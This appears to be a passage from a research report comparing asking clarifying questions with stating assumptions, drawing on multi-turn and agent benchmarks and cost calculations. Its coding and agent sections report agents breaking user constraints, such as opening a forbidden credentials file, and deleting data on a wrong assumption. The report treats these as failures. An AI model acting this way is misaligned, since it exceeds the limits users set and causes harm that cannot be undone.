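RIFTS is a benchmark of 1,740 real prompts, built from the model's most confident correct predictions. On prompts where users are likely to need to correct or clarify something, a reply gets credit only if GPT-4o-mini labels it as clarification. An answer that stated its assumption would probably have received no credit on those prompts. Seven off-the-shelf models averaged 23% across the whole benchmark, but these low scores don't show how often the models stated an assumption.

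### What users prefer and what they detect

Satisfaction ratings can't replace counts of corrections. A user who hasn't noticed a misreading has no reason to rate the reply low, and may prefer it to a question because it came sooner. Krahmer and colleagues note that the extra turns for explicit confirmation may annoy users, but the callers Bohus studied corrected errors most reliably after it.

A developer who used ratings to choose between asking and assuming could therefore pick the strategy that makes mistakes harder to notice. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that asking could even be that strategy.

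Neither the telephone studies nor the chat logs measure how often users of current assistants notice a stated assumption. That probably depends on how long the reply is and how much the user cares about the detail.

### Whether the system uses the correction

Telephone systems often failed to use the corrections they received. In *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000) found that TOOT, a train information system, misrecognised corrections more often than other utterances. Recognition tended to be worse the longer a caller waited to correct an error.

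RoomLine had a similar problem. When it confirmed a value implicitly, the value was wrong 30.3% of the time. After RoomLine applied its update rules to the caller's reply, the value was still wrong 26.1% of the time. Bohus trained a statistical model to interpret the replies, which reduced the error rate to 14.0%.

Users often have to correct a language model more than once. In WildChat, the probability that a user's turn tried to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% when the user's previous turn had also tried to fix one. Some of this increase may come from requests that are difficult throughout. Some users in the other 70% of cases will have given up, so the model didn't recover in all of them.

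### Early guesses that persist

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model learns the details of a task gradually. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

One conversation starts with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user then reveals that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting might give three hours. The right answer is five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

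Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in this form. For comparison, they also attempted it with the original instruction and with all the pieces in a single bulleted list. Scores averaged 39% lower when the pieces arrived one at a time than with the original instruction. With the bulleted list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting up the instruction did little harm in itself. The models did worse with the pieces arriving one at a time even though they could make several attempts, and the conversation ended as soon as they gave a right answer.

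Most of the fall came from inconsistency. A model's score in its better conversations (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, but the gap between better and worse conversations more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the same problem. Their replies were about a third longer than the other models' replies, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions, which a model can later mistake for what the user asked for.

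In some conversations, the simulated user ended by restating every piece of information in one message, to test whether a reminder would help. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this recap and 76.6 with it. When it received the same pieces in a list at the start, it scored 90.9. GPT-4o had all the information with either the recap or the list, so the earlier exchanges, including its own wrong answers, seem to have lowered its score in the recap conversations. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, with scores of 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4.

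This gives users a good reason to start again after a misreading, if they include the missing detail in the new request. A developer could automate this by adding the correction to the original request and generating a new answer without showing the model its old one. But the model would then lose any parts of the old answer that the user wanted to keep.

### What the test leaves open

In the test by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user supplies the next detail without saying that the last answer was wrong, so the model has to infer that its assumption no longer holds. A user who corrects a stated assumption, for example by saying "No, only the thrillers", gives a much clearer signal, and the model may handle it better.

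Most of their instructions also reveal the task in the smallest possible pieces, so they leave out more than a typical request would. But in a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

Researchers disagree about why performance falls in multi-turn conversations. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. It reports a method that reduces the fall across a range of models. If this explanation is right, stating an assumption could help by exposing the gap early, but only if the user responds to it.

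Laban and colleagues also tested older models, the newest from the generation of o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 39% figure may not apply to current models. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, the newer GPT-5.4 had short conversations. This is some indirect evidence that it didn't often ignore corrections, because ignoring them would have made the conversations longer. But real users may not identify a mistake as precisely as the simulated user did.

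### How well simulated users represent people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer service agent. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least representative of people who speak Indian English or African American Vernacular English.

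*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a larger comparison of 31 simulators and 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably than people did.

A simulated user that rarely objects would make answering first look riskier than it is, because it would leave uncorrected some misreadings that a person would have corrected. The simulated users in the tests of REVOIR and GPT-5.4 check every answer, which makes answering first look safer than it is. The τ-Bench results can't be used to correct for either bias, because customer service tasks differ from ambiguous questions.

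Until someone measures how often real users notice a wrong assumption, developers could repeat each simulated test with the user objecting to, say, 50%, 70% and 90% of misreadings. If answering first did better than asking first at all three rates, developers could choose it without knowing the true rate. If the result changed between 70% and 90%, they would know that a study with real users was worth paying for.

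## What changes when the model acts instead of only answering?

Noticing a misreading helps only if the user can still do something about it. Suppose a user tells an agent with access to the film database, "Delete horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." If the agent applies the budget only to the thrillers, it deletes twelve films. If the user meant the budget to cover both genres, seven of those films should have been kept, and telling the user "I applied the 20M budget only to the thrillers" after the deletion won't restore them.

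When the model deletes films instead of only listing them, the safer guess also changes from the longer list to the shorter one, because the user can always delete the other seven films later. The model can therefore delete the five films that match under either interpretation and ask about the rest.

Even when every action can be undone, a wrong assumption can waste hours. If an agent works for three hours before reporting back, a user who finds a misreading may have to wait another three hours for a corrected version. If all of that extra wait counts as lost time and users notice every misreading, the agent's reading would have to be right about 99% of the time for a stated assumption to do as well as a two-minute question.

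### How assumptions accumulate

The film request depends on one assumption, but a long task can involve dozens. An agent that prepares a sales report may have to assume which database to use, which year the user means, which currency to report in and whether to subtract returns. If it makes n independent assumptions, each with probability p of being right, they are all right with probability pⁿ. For ten assumptions that are each 95% likely to be right, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten such tasks would contain at least one wrong assumption. To get all ten right 95% of the time, each would need to be about 99.5% likely to be right.

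In practice, assumptions often depend on each other. An agent that assumes the wrong company will probably choose the wrong database and currency too. Mistakes then cluster in fewer tasks, so more than 60% of tasks may be entirely right, but the others contain several mistakes each.

*LHAW*, the benchmark that deletes details from long tasks, can be used to check whether missing details reduce success independently of each other. On tasks that involve calling software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 60.5% of tasks with one detail missing and 38.7% of tasks with two. If the effects were independent, the rate with two missing would be 36.6% (0.605²). GPT-5.2 succeeded on 44.7% and 40.3%, and its expected rate with two missing was 20%. All five models did better with two details missing than independence would predict, but the comparison is rough because the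 two groups contained different tasks.

### Deep research agents

A deep research agent searches the web over many steps, then writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests what these agents do when the question leaves something out. To find out what people omit, the paper uses two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who reworded each question until they got a satisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. This was most often the question's scope, such as a period or population (45%), followed by precise terminology (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

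Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and gave the complete and incomplete versions to three agents. DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR are small models trained for deep research, and the third agent was GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. The agents were not told that questions might be incomplete. The table shows what they did when all the removable details were missing from a question, and how well their reports met the needs expressed in the complete question, scored from 0 to 1.

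| Benchmark | Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Score, complete question | Score, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.840 | 0.334 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% | 0.477 | 0.308 |
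| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% | 0.524 | 0.377 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% | 0.438 | 0.207 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.457 | 0.258 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% | 0.391 | 0.214 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% | 0.431 | 0.259 |

In most runs, the agent gave no sign of having detected that information was missing. Scores fell by 26% to 65%, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so checking the sources would not alert a reader to the problem. One complete question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid to manage bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

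In three of the four conditions (scope, terminology, preferences or everything removed), reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the missing information. This doesn't mean that stating the assumption did harm, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may overlook gaps that are easy to fill and notice the ones that leave the user's meaning in doubt.

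The test also scores only the first report. When the researchers replaced the name of a fungus with "a fungus", DR Tulu wrote that it would interpret the question in terms of two kinds of system, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Someone with a particular species in mind could correct that in a few words, but the test had no turn for a reply.

The "stated an assumption" column may also overstate how much users learned. The judge saw the agent's reasoning as well as its report, so some of these assumptions may have appeared only in the reasoning.

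### Coding and other long tasks

Four studies test agents on tasks with missing information. Two use *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check whether a fix works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that had to ask questions with agents that could not, while *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) lets agents decide whether to ask. *LHAW* covers software issues, office work and tool use, and *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 tasks such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio.

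| Study | What the researchers removed | Whether the agent could ask | What proceeding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambig-SWE* | Most details of each issue, by replacing it with a short summary | It had to in one condition and couldn't in another | Every model solved significantly fewer issues than when it asked |
| *Ask or Assume?* | Crucial context from each issue | Yes, if it chose to | 54.8% solved without asking, against 70.4% with full instructions |
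| *LHAW* | One or two details | Only in the condition with a question tool | Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 47% on tool-use tasks |
| *AM-Bench* | The goal, the context or the constraints, made vague or left out | Yes, but nobody replied | Success fell from 76.5% to between 0% and 33.7% |

In *Ambig-SWE*, asking raised the number of solved issues by up to 74%. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the complete issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. Asking also took Claude Sonnet 4 more steps, about 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't ask.

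Agents were worse at deciding whether to ask. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions optional and gave each agent either the complete issue or the summary. With a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the summaries and 8% of the complete issues. When told that success depended on having all the details, it asked on 82% and 3%. Llama 3.1 asked on more than 90% of both, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

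*Ask or Assume?* tries to improve this decision by giving it to a separate agent. One agent edits the code while another watches its progress and looks for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.40% of the tasks, compared with 61.20% for a single agent that could ask.

According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post with more of the results, the two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, with an average of 3.06 questions on each. It solved 76.9% of the other tasks, almost the same as the 77.6% solved by an agent that never asked, so it seems to have been right to proceed. These figures imply that the success rate rose from about 44% to 66% on the tasks where it asked.

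Compared with never asking, the system asked about 14 questions for each extra task it solved. If each question takes the user two minutes, that is about half an hour, which is probably worth spending to fix a bug. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the system also solved 69.40% of tasks, but it asked an average of 8.71 questions on each task where it asked any.

The detector may not do as well elsewhere. *CONTRA* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that the approach in *Ask or Assume?* often misses necessary questions. The new method was better at asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four models tested, but these results come from its own developers.

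*LHAW* shows that asking helps much more on some tasks than on others. On tool-use tasks, the option to ask raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 47% to 78%. On software issues, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% with or without the option. On office tasks, no model gained more than about seven percentage points.

Asking more questions also brought diminishing returns. When told that the user was very busy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. On average, each of the extra 142 questions therefore added about half as much as each of the first 124.

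### Missing goals and missing rules

*AM-Bench* separates two kinds of agent failure: not finishing the job, and finishing it but breaking one of the user's constraints, such as a ban on reading a certain file. Huang and colleagues tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), in 20,160 runs.

| Information given to the agent | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
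|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| No context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Some of the failures in the goal and context rows came from agents that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, got no reply, and were counted as not having finished. To estimate how agents would have done with replies, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the average result for the same task under full instructions. This raised the success rate without a goal from 12.5% to 36.6%.

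The same adjustment raised success without stated constraints only from zero to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. The zero partly reflects the benchmark's design, which holds agents to restrictions nobody told them about. But real users also forget to mention that a folder is private, and an agent can't state an assumption it doesn't know it is making.

### Why these tests favour asking

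The researchers removed details that mattered. *Ambig-SWE* told GPT-4o to make each summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve the issue. Its summaries left out more code and error messages than the incomplete issues people write. *LHAW* ran its tasks first and deliberately included many in which every attempt failed without the missing detail, and these make up half of its tool-use set. A guess has almost no chance of being right on those tasks, so stating an assumption could not work as well as asking, however it was stated.

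The simulated users also make asking look better, because they have the missing information and reply immediately. None of these scores reflects the hours an agent might spend waiting for a real person to reply. *LHAW* leaves the burden of interrupting the user to future work.

Agents can also fill some gaps correctly. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder used its knowledge of internet standards to guess that a rule for two-digit years was at fault, and its fix was correct. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that such successes may reflect data leakage, meaning the model had seen the issue or its solution in training.

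### Ways to proceed without risking much

The benchmarks mostly compare asking with guessing, but a developer can often arrange the work so that a wrong guess does little harm. The simplest way is to have the agent start with steps it can undo. Reading files and running searches usually changes nothing and may answer the question. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. An agent can also make later steps easier to undo, for example by moving the films to a recycle bin instead of erasing them.

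An agent can also keep working while a question is pending. Suppose it sends its question just as the user leaves for an hour. Waiting would delay the job by an hour. If the agent instead continues with an interpretation that is 80% likely to be right, it loses that hour only one time in five, so the average delay is 12 minutes. The user still has to read the question, and the agent must put off any irreversible step until the user replies.

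OpenAI's GPT-5 prompting guide describes how Cursor, a code editor, used a similar idea. Cursor's developers found that GPT-5 sometimes interrupted longer tasks to ask for clarification or next steps. They told the model that users would see its edits as proposed changes they could reject, so it should make the edits instead of asking whether to go ahead with a plan. Cursor reported fewer interruptions, but the guide gives no measurements.

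A proposed edit works much like the appointment form in LookOut, because the user sees the result before it takes effect. This protection is weaker when the proposal runs to several hundred lines, and a wrong assumption about rounding or time zones may look like correct code. It also covers only the edits, so rejecting them won't reverse a command the agent has already run that changed a live database.

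The guide also advises developers to set different thresholds for different tools. An agent should need less uncertainty to ask before a payment than before a search, and less before deleting a file than before searching its text. This follows from the earlier inequality. If L now stands for the total loss from a wrong action, the agent should proceed when (1 − p)·L is less than c, the cost of a question, or

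p > 1 − c/L

With c = 2 minutes and invented losses, the required confidence varies widely.

| Action | Loss if the assumption is wrong | Confidence needed to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Search the film database | 0.5 minutes | None |
| Draft an edit that the user can reject | 4 minutes | 50% |
| Buy a ticket with a cancellation fee | 40 minutes | 95% |
| Delete films without a backup | 600 minutes | 99.7% |

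Few models can reliably distinguish 99% confidence from 99.7%, so a fixed rule is more practical than an estimate for the last row. The agent would ask the user to confirm every permanent deletion, unless the user had already named the exact files.

### Whether the disclosure comes in time

The GPT-5 guide's sample instruction to document assumptions after finishing suits Cursor, where changes take effect only after the user accepts them. The same instruction would be dangerous for an agent that can send payments, so it must be used together with the guide's advice on thresholds. The Model Spec also calls for more caution with actions than with answers.

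For a research report, disclosing the assumption at the end can stop the user from relying on a wrong answer, but it comes too late to save the work. Stating it before the first search can prevent most of that loss, but only if the user is watching. A user who corrects the assumption after five minutes loses those five minutes instead of three hours. If the correction takes another three minutes and reading the disclosure takes 0.1 minutes, a stated assumption that is right 80% of the time takes an average of 1.7 minutes (0.1 + 0.2 × 8), slightly less than the two-minute question.

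An agent can also ask its questions too late. The blog post reports that in *Ask or Assume?*, the single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already committed to an approach. The two-agent system asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages.

Rules the agent doesn't know about are harder to handle, because the agent has no assumption to disclose. In *AM-Bench*'s permissions task, an agent can set every permission correctly and still fail because it opened a forbidden source of credentials. If the agent reports this only in its final summary, the user can change the password but can't undo the access. The agent could instead announce the action beforehand by saying, "I'm about to open the credentials file to finish the setup." The user can then object even if the agent doesn't know the rule exists, provided the agent waits for an answer before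 opening the file.
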